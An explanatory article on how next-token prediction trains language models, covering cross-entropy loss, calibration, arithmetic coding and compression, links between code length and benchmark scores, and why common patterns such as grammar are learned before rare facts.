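# Next-token prediction: why it teaches language models grammar, meaning and task formats, and why it does not secure truth

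## What a language model is trained to predict

Next-token prediction is the first stage in training large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers feed a neural network a very large amount of text, most of it from the web, and adjust the network so that at every point it gives more probability to whatever comes next in the text. Nobody labels the sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, true or false. The resulting models nevertheless have a good command of grammar, a large store of facts and some ability to do tasks from a description, but they also produce fluent statements that are wrong.

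The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a context (the words so far) and assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "So long and thanks for", the book's example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model spreads the probability over its whole vocabulary rather than four words.

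### Tokens and the loss

The units in that vocabulary are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to a word, often with the space attached. In other languages, tokens tend to be smaller. For example, a 12-word German sentence in Jurafsky and Martin's book is split into 27 tokens.

A model that only ever predicts one token still defines a probability for a text of any length. Write the text as x₁ … xₙ. The chain rule of probability gives

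p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) = ∏ p(xₜ | x<ₜ)

where x<ₜ stands for all the tokens before position t. This is an identity and involves no approximation. If every next-token probability is right, the probability of the whole text is right too.

*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the usual training objective, which is to choose the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to maximise the log of this product, summed over the training corpus. This is equivalent to minimising its negative, the cross-entropy loss. For a single token the loss is −log p(actual next token), and the loss of a text is the average over its tokens. With logarithms in base 2, the loss is zero when the actual token has a probability of 1 and one bit when it has a probability of ½, and each further halving adds one bit.

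A very simple model lets a reader do the sum by hand. In a 2025 draft chapter of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin estimate probabilities from the Berkeley Restaurant Project, a set of questions that people put to an old dialogue system about restaurants. Theirs is a bigram model, which looks only at the one word before. For the sentence "I want English food", with words as tokens and the end of the sentence counted as a token of its own, it gives these values:

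| Token | Context the model uses | Probability | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | start of sentence | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| want | I | 0.33 | 1.60 |
| English | want | 0.0011 | 9.83 |
| food | English | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| end of sentence | food | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The probabilities multiply to about 0.000031. The losses add up to just under 15 bits, or 3.0 bits per token. Almost two thirds of the total comes from the word "English". Replacing it with "Chinese" lowers the average to about 2.5 bits, because the system's users asked for Chinese food more often. So even this crude model has learned some grammar ("want" often follows "I") and a fact about local taste, and both lower its loss in the same way.

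More context usually lowers the loss. Lascarides, in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, works through "I spent three years before the mast" and gets about 6 bits per word from a bigram model, against about 11 from a model that uses only the overall frequency of each word. Large language models use the same formula with contexts of many thousands of tokens. During training the context is always the real text: whatever the model predicted at one position, the next position starts from the token that the author wrote. Most software uses natural logarithms in place of base 2, which, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, point out, changes the loss only by a constant factor. (Measured in bits, the loss is also the length of a code for the text, by way of a technique called arithmetic coding.)

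### Why matching the text gives the lowest loss

Suppose that in some corpus "all" follows "So long and thanks for" half the time, and "the" and "your" each follow it a quarter of the time. Call this distribution p and the model's distribution q. Which q minimizes the expected loss?

Setting q equal to p gives a loss of 1 bit on "all" and 2 bits on each of the others, so 1.5 bits on average. This quantity is the entropy of p:

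H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy measures how much the next token varies, and it belongs to the text alone. Now let a model swap the first two words, with ¼ on "all", ½ on "the" and ¼ on "your". Its expected loss is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.75 bits. The extra quarter of a bit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the text distribution to the model:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

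The general result takes one line. Since −log q(x) = −log p(x) + log [p(x)/q(x)], averaging both sides over p gives

expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. (The proof uses the inequality ln z ≤ z − 1, which is an equality only at z = 1. Setting z = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over p gives the negative of the KL divergence on the left and at most zero on the right.) The model does not affect the first term, so training can only shrink the second, which is zero exactly when the model reproduces the distribution of the text.

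Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, call the entropy the irreducible part of the loss and give the many ways of phrasing the same fact as one source of it. A reader who knows the fact still cannot tell which phrasing is coming. Nobody knows the exact entropy of ordinary written language, so the loss alone is not enough to tell how far a model is from the best possible one. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) therefore treats this gap per token as an unknown, ε.

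A scoring rule is strictly proper if the true distribution, and no other, gets the best expected score. Fewer rules meet this condition than it may seem. Jurafsky and Martin first describe evaluation informally, as giving a model credit in proportion to the probability it assigns to the correct word. Taken literally, that rule would be improper. In the example above, a model that matches the text would score ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + ¼ × ¼ = 0.375 on average, while a model that put all its probability on "all" would score 0.5. Under log loss, the second model has infinite expected loss, because it gives zero probability to words that appear half the time. Even if it put 0.98 on "all" and 0.01 on each of the other words, its expected loss would be about 3.3 bits, more than double the minimum, although its top choice would be correct as often as any model's could be.

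*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) trains models with other strictly proper rules, such as the Brier score, which is based on squared errors. It shows that, like log loss, each of these rules, applied token by token, reaches its optimum only when every conditional probability matches the text's. Log loss is convenient because, unlike the other rules, adding it up over tokens gives the same loss as scoring the whole sequence at once.

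A real model does not reach this minimum, because it has limited capacity and is trained on a finite sample of text. The p in the formula is the distribution of the text that the developers collected and kept after filtering, including its errors.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.3 turn out to be the actual next token. A model that matches the text exactly is calibrated, but low loss requires more than calibration. A model that ignored the context and always gave each word its overall frequency would also be calibrated, yet it would be nearly useless, with a loss like the 11 bits per word in Lascarides's example.

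Calibration also has a second meaning, which is easily confused with the first. When Jurafsky and Martin write that language models are not well calibrated, they mean that the accuracy of a model's claims does not match the score or probability attached to them. The observed frequency in this sense is how often an answer is correct, whereas in next-token calibration it is how often a word occurs in text. The two agree if the text that follows a question is nearly always the right answer, but they can differ a lot otherwise. Calibration to text does not protect against false statements, and some mathematical results show that it implies a minimum rate of them.

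### Base models, post-trained models and sampled text

Next-token training on a large corpus produces a base model, which hardly anyone outside research uses directly. Jurafsky and Martin reprint two failures from early work on GPT, OpenAI's series of models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it completed the English sentence. Both outputs are reasonable continuations, since the web contains lists of similar requests and stories about small dogs.

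Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In Jurafsky and Martin's account it has three stages, and they differ in how far they leave the original objective behind:

- Instruction tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss and applies it only to the responses in a collection of instructions and responses. The result about matching a distribution still applies, with the example responses as the new target.
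- Preference alignment uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the other.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises the probability of responses that pass an automatic check, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem.

In the last two stages of training, the model learns to earn a reward rather than to reproduce text, and the reward need not depend on truth. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a public preference dataset, where the question was whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The chosen answer claimed that in the US all processed foods in bottles are called smoothies, and the rejected answer was just "Yes".

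Huang and colleagues restrict their main analysis to base models because, they note, fine-tuned models no longer model the next token of arbitrary text. The same caution applies to evidence about next-token prediction in general, because an observation on a finished assistant may reflect the original objective, the later training, or a mixture of the two that is hard to separate.

A language model's output also depends on decoding, a separate procedure that picks a token from the network's probability distribution, appends it to the context and repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which tends to give generic and repetitive text. Random sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probability, so unlikely tokens can add up to a problem. If ten thousand unsuitable tokens have a probability of 0.00001 each, one draw in ten will on average pick one of them. A common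 compromise is to divide the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. How often a word appears in the output can therefore differ a good deal from the probability the model gave it, and a single odd sentence may just be the result of an unlucky draw.

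During generation, the model also continues its own earlier output, whereas the training loss is computed only on real text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) makes the effect of this change measurable by defining a model as entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its loss on real text. A model identical to the text distribution would meet this condition because both quantities would equal H(p), but an imperfect model might not.

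### Probable, consistent and true

Here, a statement is probable if the model assigns it high probability in its context. It is consistent if it does not contradict the model's other statements about the same fact. It is true if it describes the world correctly, whatever the training text contains.

In English text, "twice" almost always follows "Lightning never strikes the same place", so a model with low loss will give it a probability near 1. That correctly predicts the text, even though the sentence is false, since lightning hits tall masts repeatedly. Adding "There is a saying that" to the front makes the whole sentence true but hardly changes the probability of "twice".

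The same model may also give high probability to "yes" when a question in the style of an engineering manual asks whether a mast still needs protection after its first strike. The two answers are inconsistent, though each is probable in its own setting. If the model gave high probability to denials of repeated strikes in every setting, its answers would be consistent but wrong. Low probability does not show that a sentence is false. "I want English food" had a probability of 0.000031, but a person who says it presumably does want English food.

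Of these properties, only probability appears in the loss. The other two can affect the loss through p, the distribution of the text, to the extent that people who write about the same world tend to describe it accurately and agree with one another.

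## Why better prediction means shorter code

The bigram model of restaurant questions gave "I want English food" a loss of just under 15 bits. If a sender and a receiver both have that model, the sender can transmit the sentence in 16 binary digits, and the receiver can recover it exactly. The sentence would take 152 digits at the usual eight bits per character. Arithmetic coding, the method that turns the model's probabilities into digits, produces a code whose length is within 2 bits of the text's total loss.

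### Arithmetic coding step by step

The encoder represents a whole text as one number between 0 and 1. It starts with the interval [0, 1) and divides it into one piece for every token in the vocabulary, in a fixed order, with each piece as wide as the probability the model gives that token. The encoder keeps the piece for the actual token. Then it runs the model again with that token in the context, divides the kept piece in proportion to the new probabilities, and repeats this until the text ends. Any number in the final interval identifies the text, so the encoder picks one with a short binary form.

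Suppose the text is "the ship sank", and the model gives the three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Where each piece lies depends on the order of the vocabulary. With one possible order, the steps are:

| Token | Probability | Interval that remains | Width | Bits so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | [0, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| ship | 1/4 | [1/8, 1/4) | 1/8 | 3 |
| sank | 1/8 | [13/64, 14/64) | 1/64 | 6 |

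In binary, 13/64 is 0.001101, and every number that starts with 0.001101 lies in the final interval. The code is therefore 001101, which is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits long. The decoder runs the same model and reverses the steps. The number 13/64 lies in the piece for "the", so the first word is "the". The decoder then adds "the" to the context, computes the next set of pieces, finds 13/64 in the piece for "ship", and so on.

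A model that gave each of these three words a probability of 1/2 would leave an interval of width 1/8 and need only 3 bits. Because its probabilities must add up to 1, it would have less probability left for other words, so texts that continue with those words would get longer codes.

By the chain rule, the width of the final interval is the product of the token probabilities, which is the probability of the whole text. An interval of width w contains a number with about −log₂ w binary digits, so

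code length ≈ −log₂ p(x₁ … xₙ) = Σ −log₂ p(xₜ | x<ₜ)

The right-hand side is the sum of the token losses. The code may need up to 2 extra bits because most intervals do not line up with binary fractions as neatly as the one in the example. This overhead occurs once per text, regardless of length. Giving each token its own codeword would make the code for predictable text much longer, because every codeword takes at least one bit. Arithmetic coding adds only about 0.03 bits for a token with probability 0.98.

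The average code length over texts is H(p) + KL(p‖q), plus at most 2 bits. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code of this kind can average fewer than H(p) bits, so the irreducible entropy of a text source is also the limit on how far it can be compressed. The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed because the model is imperfect. As *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) points out, the difference between two models' losses is the number of extra bits per token that the worse one needs.

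### Language models as compressors

Researchers have paired neural networks with arithmetic coders since the 1990s. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues did this with large language models. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, used that company's Chinchilla, with up to 70 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 2, without changing their weights. They also trained far smaller networks on the first 100 million bytes of English Wikipedia. They tested the models on one-gigabyte files of Wikipedia text (a longer stretch than the training data), greyscale patches from photographs, and recorded speech. Because the models had short contexts, the team cut each file into 2,048-byte pieces and coded each piece separately.

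The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. For gzip, a standard compression program, it shows the result on the uncut file, which gzip compresses better than a file cut into pieces.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, model size counted | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| Small network, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 17.7 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
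| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 1,408.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 14,008.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Chinchilla beat gzip on Wikipedia, as expected, but it also beat PNG, an image format, which compressed the photographs to 58.5% of their original size, and FLAC, an audio format, which compressed the speech to 30.3%. (The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla even lower figures, 43.4% and 16.4%.) Because Chinchilla was trained on text, Delétang and colleagues attribute the result to adaptation within each piece, with the model's predictions improving as more of the image or recording enters the context. The small network, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images.

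The absurd-looking figures in the column that counts model size reflect a serious objection, because a receiver cannot decode anything without the model. At two bytes each, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, while using them to compress the data saves less than one gigabyte. The gzip program takes up a few kilobytes at most. The 3.2-million-parameter network still beats gzip when its weights are counted, although it was trained on a tenth of its test file. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the weights add little to the total only when the model compresses many terabytes.

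Adding the size of the model to the length of the code gives a two-part code. Delétang and colleagues mention an alternative, online coding, which doesn't require sending the weights. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and training program, and both train the network on each stretch of text after it is sent. The total length is that of the program, which is short, plus the network's loss on each token before it has trained on that token. Fabrice Bellard has built compressors that work this way. *Know Your Limits* (2025), which cites his work, gives a rate of 0.85 bits per byte of Wikipedia text for compressors based on transformers, the usual architecture of language models, and 2.58 for gzip. These rates correspond to about 11% and 32% of the original size.

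### From a compressor back to a predictor

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. Delétang and colleagues did the reverse, turning gzip into a predictor by measuring how much each possible next byte would lengthen the compressed file. If a byte adds 3 bits, it gets a weight of 2⁻³, or 1/8. When they used gzip to fill in the right halves of photographs, the results were much noisier than Chinchilla's.

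Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, explain why the return trip is harder. Their main theorem is about monotone compressors, meaning ones that preserve order: if one text comes before another in dictionary order, its code also comes before the other's code. Arithmetic coding has this property because it lays out the pieces of the interval in order. Call a predictor δ-optimal if its expected loss on a complete text is at most δ bits above the entropy, and a compressor δ-optimal if its expected code length is. The theorem has two parts:

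- From an efficient δ-optimal predictor one can build an efficient monotone compressor that is (δ + 2)-optimal.
- From an efficient monotone compressor that is δ-optimal one can build an efficient δ-optimal predictor.

"Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the length of the text. Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. The proof of the converse uses a random process that flips coins until the digits form a valid codeword, then outputs the text that it stands for. A text with a 6-bit code appears with a probability of at least 2⁻⁶, so its loss under this process is at most 6 bits. Because the code preserves dictionary order, the coin-flip sequences that produce texts beginning with "the ship" form one unbroken block. A binary search finds the two ends of the block, and its size gives the probability that a text begins with "the ship".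 Dividing the probability for "the ship sank", found the same way, by this number gives the probability of "sank" after "the ship".

The byte-by-byte method can lose a little at every step instead. Mazor and colleagues consider a source that independently produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. File lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the weights are always powers of 2, and the closest probabilities they can give are 2/3 and 1/3. This wastes about 0.014 bits per symbol, so the loss grows with the length of the sequence and reaches about 14 bits after a thousand symbols.

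Mazor and colleagues show that if one-way functions exist, order preservation is essential and not just convenient for the proof. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, though nobody has proved it. They make it possible to stretch a random seed of n bits into 2n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Consider texts that consist of these 2n bits followed by the seed. An ideal compressor keeps only the seed, because the decoder can recompute the rest from it, so the code takes n bits, which is exactly the entropy. An efficient predictor that reads from left to right reaches the stretched bits first and can do hardly better than guess them. Its loss exceeds the entropy by nearly n bits or more, and this excess grows with the length of the text. If the seed came first, the predictor could easily compute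 the stretched bits from it.

So a program may compress a source perfectly and still be no help in predicting it. The slogan that prediction and compression are the same thing holds for compressors that preserve order, and extending it to all compressors would require most of modern cryptography to fail. (Mazor and colleagues also prove a near-converse: if no one-way functions exist, even in a slightly weaker sense, every efficient compressor yields a predictor that is almost as good.)

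### Short codes and compact models

People who say that a language model "compresses" its training text may mean that the text has a short code once the sender and receiver both have the model, which low loss guarantees. They may instead mean that the model itself contains a compact description of the text, in which a few general rules cover many cases, but low loss does not guarantee this.

A corpus might contain a thousand different sums, such as "17 + 25 = 42", all with two-digit answers. One network stores the thousand answers in a table, and another adds the numbers. Both give probability 1 to every answer in the corpus, so both have zero training loss on the answers, which take up no space in either code. The difference appears on a sum that is missing from the corpus, because the table has no entry for it. If the first network spreads its probability evenly over the 90 two-digit answers,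 it needs about 6.5 bits to encode the correct one, while the network that adds still needs none.

*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) describes generalisation as putting reusable regularities into the model and leaving whatever is peculiar to one sample in the code. This description fits the network that adds well. But training alone does not enforce this division when the network has room to store the peculiarities too. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 times as much space as the Wikipedia file it compressed, so its short codes for that file are not evidence of compactness.

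Researchers therefore measure loss on held-out text, which is text kept out of the training data. A table of stored passages cannot help predict a passage it does not contain, so low held-out loss shows that the model has learned something that applies beyond its training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, with only 200 million tokens of training text, making the network larger brought little benefit under the standard recipe. After the researchers added regularisation, a family of techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, larger networks got steadily better on both held-out text and benchmarks.

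A test on held-out text is reliable only if that text is separate from the training data. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) took programs from GitHub repositories that were newer than their models' training data, but still had to remove near-duplicates because old code reappears in new repositories. Even a clean test doesn't show what the model learned that carries over to new text, which may be a rule for addition or a large stock of common phrases. Code length also doesn't show whether information was stored in the model's weights or worked out from its context, a distinction made in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026). Chinchilla must have worked information out from context when it compressed the photographs.

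### Code length and benchmark scores

If code length on held-out text reflects a general ability, models that achieve shorter codes should also perform better on tasks. Huang and colleagues tested this on 31 public models and 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. They measured code length in bits per character because the models split text into different tokens. The test text was roughly 100 million characters each of recent web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers. "Intelligence" in their title means the average benchmark score.

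The correlation between this average and the bits per character was −0.93, where −1 would mean that scores rise in a perfectly straight line as the code gets shorter. Scores were typically about three percentage points off the fitted line, not much more than the difference a change of prompt can make. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95. The models differed in size, training data and tokenizer, and two also differed in architecture, so the result is more impressive than a similar correlation among versions of one model.

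The fit depends on choosing suitable text. Code length on web pages was a much weaker guide to mathematics scores. Scores on MMLU, a benchmark built largely from exam questions, had a correlation of −0.89 with code length on web pages and −0.93 with code length on textbooks. Huang and colleagues also left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit, because a statistical check suggested that they had trained on some of the test questions. The Qwen models scored above the line, as such training would predict. The exclusion seems fair, but the fit can fail when a model has trained on the benchmark, since this can raise its score without a matching improvement in compression.

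Later work also found a correlation, but a logarithmic one rather than a linear one. Xuyang and colleagues repeated the coding part with newer models and at first found no clear relationship between bits per character and scores on the Python benchmarks that Huang and colleagues had used. This was partly because of how the models formatted their answers. On one benchmark, the scoring program could extract no code from 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers. After brief extra training on the expected format, that number fell to one. With all the models prepared this way, and with more programming languages and types of task, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. On such a curve, the same reduction in bits raises the score more for a strong model than for a weak one. The logarithmic fit had an error of 0.057 and the linear fit 0.115, but these errors are only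 roughly comparable because the first fit is to the logarithm of the score and the second to the score itself. The relationship was weaker for single tasks and for the database language SQL.

Other studies suggest that the training data matters a great deal:

- Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues: with the training data fixed, models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer.
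- *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, fall on a single curve when benchmark results are plotted against held-out bits per byte. For the harder benchmarks, however, the "result" is itself a loss, namely the number of bits per byte that the correct answer costs.
- *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports models with the same validation loss and different benchmark results, and proposes giving some tokens more weight than others when computing the loss.

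The averaging also hides differences between tasks. Lourie and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which as few as 39% of individual tasks improved reliably with scale.

None of these correlations shows that a shorter code causes better performance, since developers with more computing power and better data tend to get both. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) comes closer to an experiment, changing only the weight decay while holding the model and the amount of data fixed. A one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model reached a held-out loss of 2.6088 at the usual weight decay, and 2.6208 and 2.7064 at two higher values. After fine-tuning, the two versions with higher loss did noticeably better. Small differences in loss are therefore a poor basis for choosing between models, at least when more training will follow. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* seems right to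 treat as speculation the idea that most capabilities improve whenever the loss falls.

### Whether prediction requires understanding

People often make a stronger claim for next-token prediction, that predicting text well requires a model of whatever produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, argued this in 2023. One of his examples was a detective novel that breaks off just before the detective names the culprit. He argued that a language model must have followed the plot to predict the name.

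Mazor and colleagues trace the link between understanding and short description to Shannon's papers of 1948 and 1951. In 1999 Matthew Mahoney proposed text compression as a test for artificial intelligence, and since 2006 the Hutter Prize has paid people for compressing part of Wikipedia.

The most exact version comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described an ideal predictor that averages over every predictor one could write as a computer program. A program q with a length of ℓ(q) bits gets a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so short programs count for more. The probability of a text x is then

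S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x)

Each term in the sum is at most as large as the whole. Taking logarithms gives, for every program q,

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

Suppose the true source of some text is an 80,000-bit program. Solomonoff's predictor then has a total loss at most 80,000 bits higher than the source's own, however long the text is. This predictor achieves low loss by finding short programs that behave like the source.

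A language model's loss provably reaches its minimum only when the model reproduces the distribution of the text, and low loss provably means short code. That distribution clearly depends on the people who wrote the text and the world they wrote about. But the model only has to match the distribution, and very different processes can produce the same one. For example, a clerk who adds on paper and a clerk who uses an abacus produce the same column of figures, so a model could not learn from the figures which method the clerk used.

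The mathematics also describes the minimum possible loss, which no real model reaches. If the detective novel has eight equally likely suspects, working out the culprit saves 3 bits, or 0.00003 bits per token over 100,000 tokens. A model could therefore come extremely close to the lowest possible average loss without ever identifying a culprit. However, a model that has already learned everything easier can improve only by learning things like this, and the savings add up over millions of texts. This creates an incentive to learn them, but whether training gets that far is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the network's capacity, among other things.

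Solomonoff's guarantee does not extend to real language models, because his predictor requires a sum over all possible programs, which no computer can carry out. Nobody has proved that training a neural network by small adjustments favours short programs in the same way. Mazor and colleagues show that a source can be very simple, just a seed and a rule for stretching it, and still be unpredictable to every efficient predictor. Ordinary prose is presumably much easier to predict, given how far language models have already compressed it, but this is an observation about prose and these models, and does not follow from the equivalence of prediction and compression.

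If "understanding" a text means predicting what its source would write, a perfect predictor understands it by definition, and real models understand it to the extent that their held-out loss is low. If it means having an internal model of ships, suspects or arithmetic, the loss alone cannot show whether a model understands.

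## Why common patterns are learned before rare ones

Naming the culprit in a detective novel barely lowers a model's average loss, because it helps at only one token in 100,000. A grammatical rule that helps a little in every sentence lowers it far more. In terms of code length, the value of a pattern is

total saving = number of times the pattern applies × bits saved each time

Suppose a corpus has a million tokens, and verb agreement ("the ship sinks", but "the ships sink") matters at one token in 20. If a model that has learned the rule saves an average of half a bit at each of those 50,000 tokens, the rule saves 25,000 bits in total. Suppose the corpus also mentions three times that a certain lighthouse opened in 1871, and a model that has stored the date saves 10 bits each time, or 30 bits in total. The rule then saves over 800 times as many bits in total as the date, even though the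 date saves 20 times as many per use.

When a model has limited room, the space each pattern needs also matters. If the rule takes 2,000 bits to store, it saves 12.5 bits for every bit stored. If the date takes 40 bits, it saves only 0.75 for every bit stored, so storing it uses more bits than it saves. In a corpus of two million tokens with the same proportions, the date appears six times and saves 60 bits, so it is worth storing. The rule saves more bits than it uses after 80,000 tokens, and the date only after about 1.3 million.

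Training a neural network has a similar effect to this calculation, though nobody programs the calculation in. Each training step adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss on a batch of text. A batch of 10,000 tokens has about 500 places where agreement matters, so the agreement rule affects every update. The date affects very few updates, because on average only one batch in 33 mentions the lighthouse.

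### Two-part codes and the structure function

A two-part code, which counts the bits for the model as well as those for the text, gives an upper limit on the complexity of the text. For any text X and model M,

K(X) ≤ K(M) + L_M(X) + a constant

K(X) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the text, the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. K(M) is the same quantity for the model, and L_M(X) is the text's code length under that model. The inequality holds because a program can print the text by storing the model and the encoded text and then decoding it, so the shortest program cannot be much longer than that program.

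Pan and colleagues study how the second part shrinks as the first grows. For this they use the Kolmogorov structure function, which gives the shortest code that any model within a size budget of s bits can achieve:

h_X(s) = min { −log₂ P_M(X) : K(M) ≤ s }

A long string of binary digits in three stretches can illustrate why models learn common patterns before rare ones. The first stretch alternates 0 and 1, the second has a 1 inserted at every prime-numbered position, and the third is random. Under a small limit on model size, the best model captures only the alternation. When the limit is large enough for a program that generates primes, the code length drops again. After that, each extra bit in the model saves only one bit of code, because the model can only copy out the random digits.

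Ordinary text presumably has many patterns of gradually decreasing frequency, so the steps would blur into a smooth curve. Pan and colleagues expect grammar to come first on this curve, then widely repeated facts, then rarer ones, and finally noise such as the exact wording of a sentence. But the general theory doesn't require this order. The function can have practically any shape that meets a few constraints, such as never rising, so the order depends on the text. No one can compute the function either, because no algorithm finds the shortest program for every text.

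### The Syntax-Knowledge model

Pan and colleagues therefore make assumptions about text. Their Syntax-Knowledge model uses two components to generate artificial sentences. The knowledge component picks a fact, for example that Alice was born on January 1, 2000. The syntax component picks a template for that kind of fact, such as "[Subject] was born on [Date]" or "[Subject] entered the world on [Date]".

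The syntax component has a fixed number of parameters, however many sentences the source produces. The knowledge component keeps growing through a random process in which each new sentence's fact either joins an existing cluster of related facts or starts a new one. If there are K clusters and cluster k contains N_k facts, the n-th fact joins cluster k with probability (N_k − α)/(n − 1 + β) and starts a new cluster with probability (β + αK)/(n − 1 + β).

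Suppose α is 0.5, β is 1, and nine customers sit at tables of six, two and one. The tenth customer joins these tables with probabilities of 0.55, 0.15 and 0.05, and starts a new one with probability 0.25. Popular tables attract most newcomers, but new tables never stop appearing. In the long run, the cluster frequencies follow a power law, in which the probability of the i-th most common cluster is roughly proportional to i^(−1/α).

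The main theorem concerns redundancy, which is the KL divergence under another name, here counted in bits per sentence. For the best possible predictor, which starts with a prior over all sources of this kind and updates it by Bayes's rule, the average redundancy is

Õ( C_knw / N^(1−α) + C_syn / N )

- N is the number of sentences.
- C_knw is the number of parameters that describe one cluster of facts.
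- C_syn is the number of parameters that describe all the templates together.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the same number as in the restaurant. A higher α means more new clusters and a larger share of rare facts.
- Õ means "at most this, up to constant and logarithmic factors".

The two powers of N come from averaging the bits needed for learning over the N sentences in the corpus. Learning the templates takes about C_syn bits once, or C_syn/N per sentence. The number of clusters worth describing grows like N^α, so learning them takes about C_knw × N^α bits, or C_knw × N^(α−1) per sentence, which is the knowledge term. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as much text makes the syntax term a hundred times smaller but the knowledge term only ten times smaller.

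### What puts syntax first

The fast rate for syntax follows from the assumption that syntax has a fixed size. Real languages also have rare constructions, and if the syntax component kept growing, it would have a slow term too. The early phase that Pan and colleagues describe, in which most of the improvement comes from syntax, also depends on the constants, because the syntax term is larger only while N^α is below C_syn/C_knw. With α at 0.5 and C_syn a thousand times C_knw, the phase lasts for a million sentences, but with equal constants it would never happen. A large ratio is plausible, since C_syn covers all the templates and C_knw covers just one cluster.

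The theorem also gives only an upper bound on a sum, so it cannot establish which part falls first. For facts alone, posed as questions and answers, Pan and colleagues prove a matching lower bound under further assumptions, so redundancy in that setting does fall at the rate N^(α−1). They have no such result for syntax. The claim that models learn common patterns before rare ones is therefore better supported than the claim that they learn syntax before knowledge, and grammar comes early mostly because most of it is common.

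### Facts that a small model never learns

More text does not fix everything if the model is too small. For this case Pan and colleagues leave syntax out and consider the best possible model with room for C bits. It assigns mᵢ bits to cluster i, which has probability pᵢ, so as to minimise

Σ pᵢ Dᵢ(mᵢ), subject to Σ mᵢ ≤ C

where Dᵢ(mᵢ) is the redundancy that remains on that cluster. Each bit goes where frequency times reduction is greatest, as in the formula for total saving. If Dᵢ falls exponentially, common clusters give diminishing returns and the model gradually adds rarer ones. Clusters past a cutoff roughly proportional to C get no bits at all, however long training lasts. The redundancy left over is proportional to C^(1−1/α), so with α at 0.5 doubling the capacity halves it.

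To test this, the team generated profiles of 400,000 invented people, each with a date and city of birth, a university, a subject of study, an employer and the employer's city. A few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely, following a power law. Small networks improved only on the most frequent people, and larger ones gradually learned the rest as well. A network with 7.2 million parameters consistently got facts wrong if they occurred fewer than 508 times, no matter how many times it was trained on the data.

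The threshold of 508 is specific to this experiment, because it depends on what else the network has to store in the same space. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models can store up to 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. By that estimate, this network could store at most 36 bits per person, and a date of birth within a single century takes about 15 bits.

When every person appeared equally often, the loss barely changed as networks grew, then dropped sharply at a critical size. The theory does not cover this case, but the savings formula makes the result unsurprising, since it gives no reason to store one person before another. The smallest networks still correctly named the employer's city about 7% of the time. They had learned to answer "New York", which takes very little capacity to store and was correct for 7% of people.

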